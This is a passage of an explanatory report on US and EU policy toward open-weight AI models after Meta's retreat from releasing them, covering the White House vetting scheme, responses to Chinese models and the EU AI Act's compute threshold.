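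Meta's retreat mattered for open-weight releases mainly because it removed the best counterexample to the claim that a large company could not afford to publish its flagship model. Until 2025, that counterexample was Llama. Afterwards, the main counterexamples were Chinese, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have reasons to publish that an American company may not share.

### How governments responded

The US government began asking for more open-weight models just as Meta became more cautious about releasing them. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a week before Zuckerberg's memo. The plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models on the grounds that they could become global standards and that the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values". It proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, but let developers decide whether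 to release their models. It did not mention the reports about Meta's new lab.

In August 2026 the White House gave open models a more concrete advantage. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models would exclude open ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the scheme covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that officials might include open models later if those models improve sharply. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

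This is a strange result from a safety point of view, since a review before release is most useful when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. It makes more sense if officials were thinking about capability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Six days after the reports, Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised Muse Spark 1.2. No source links the release to the reports, and Meta must have prepared it well before they appeared.

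Washington's support for open-weight AI had limits. That same month, the White House left it off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

Officials paid much more attention to Chinese models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, they considered procurement rules, security warnings and other ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese AI without banning it, according to an Axios report described in ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over claims of large-scale distillation. It describes a mixture of technical defences, narrower restrictions and support for American open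 models. Meta's retreat may have made officials more anxious by leaving fewer American alternatives, but the documented trigger was Moonshot's success.

The European Union had already adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law spares developers of open-source models some of the documentation that other developers must give regulators and companies building on their models. A developer loses this exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer may still publish the weights, but must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

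Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the threshold, but only 2.2 × 10²⁴ to train Llama 4 Maverick. Its estimates for gpt-oss and Kimi K2.5 are also well below the threshold, although both are more capable than Llama 3.1. The threshold therefore covers Meta's 2024 flagship but not several better models released later, unless regulators designate them for other reasons.

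Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, models also don't qualify for the exemption if their licences restrict commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. Muse Spark Open's revenue threshold would probably disqualify it whatever its training cost. Llama's rule for companies with more than 700 million users would have had the same effect, so Meta's move to tiered release changed little about its position under European law.
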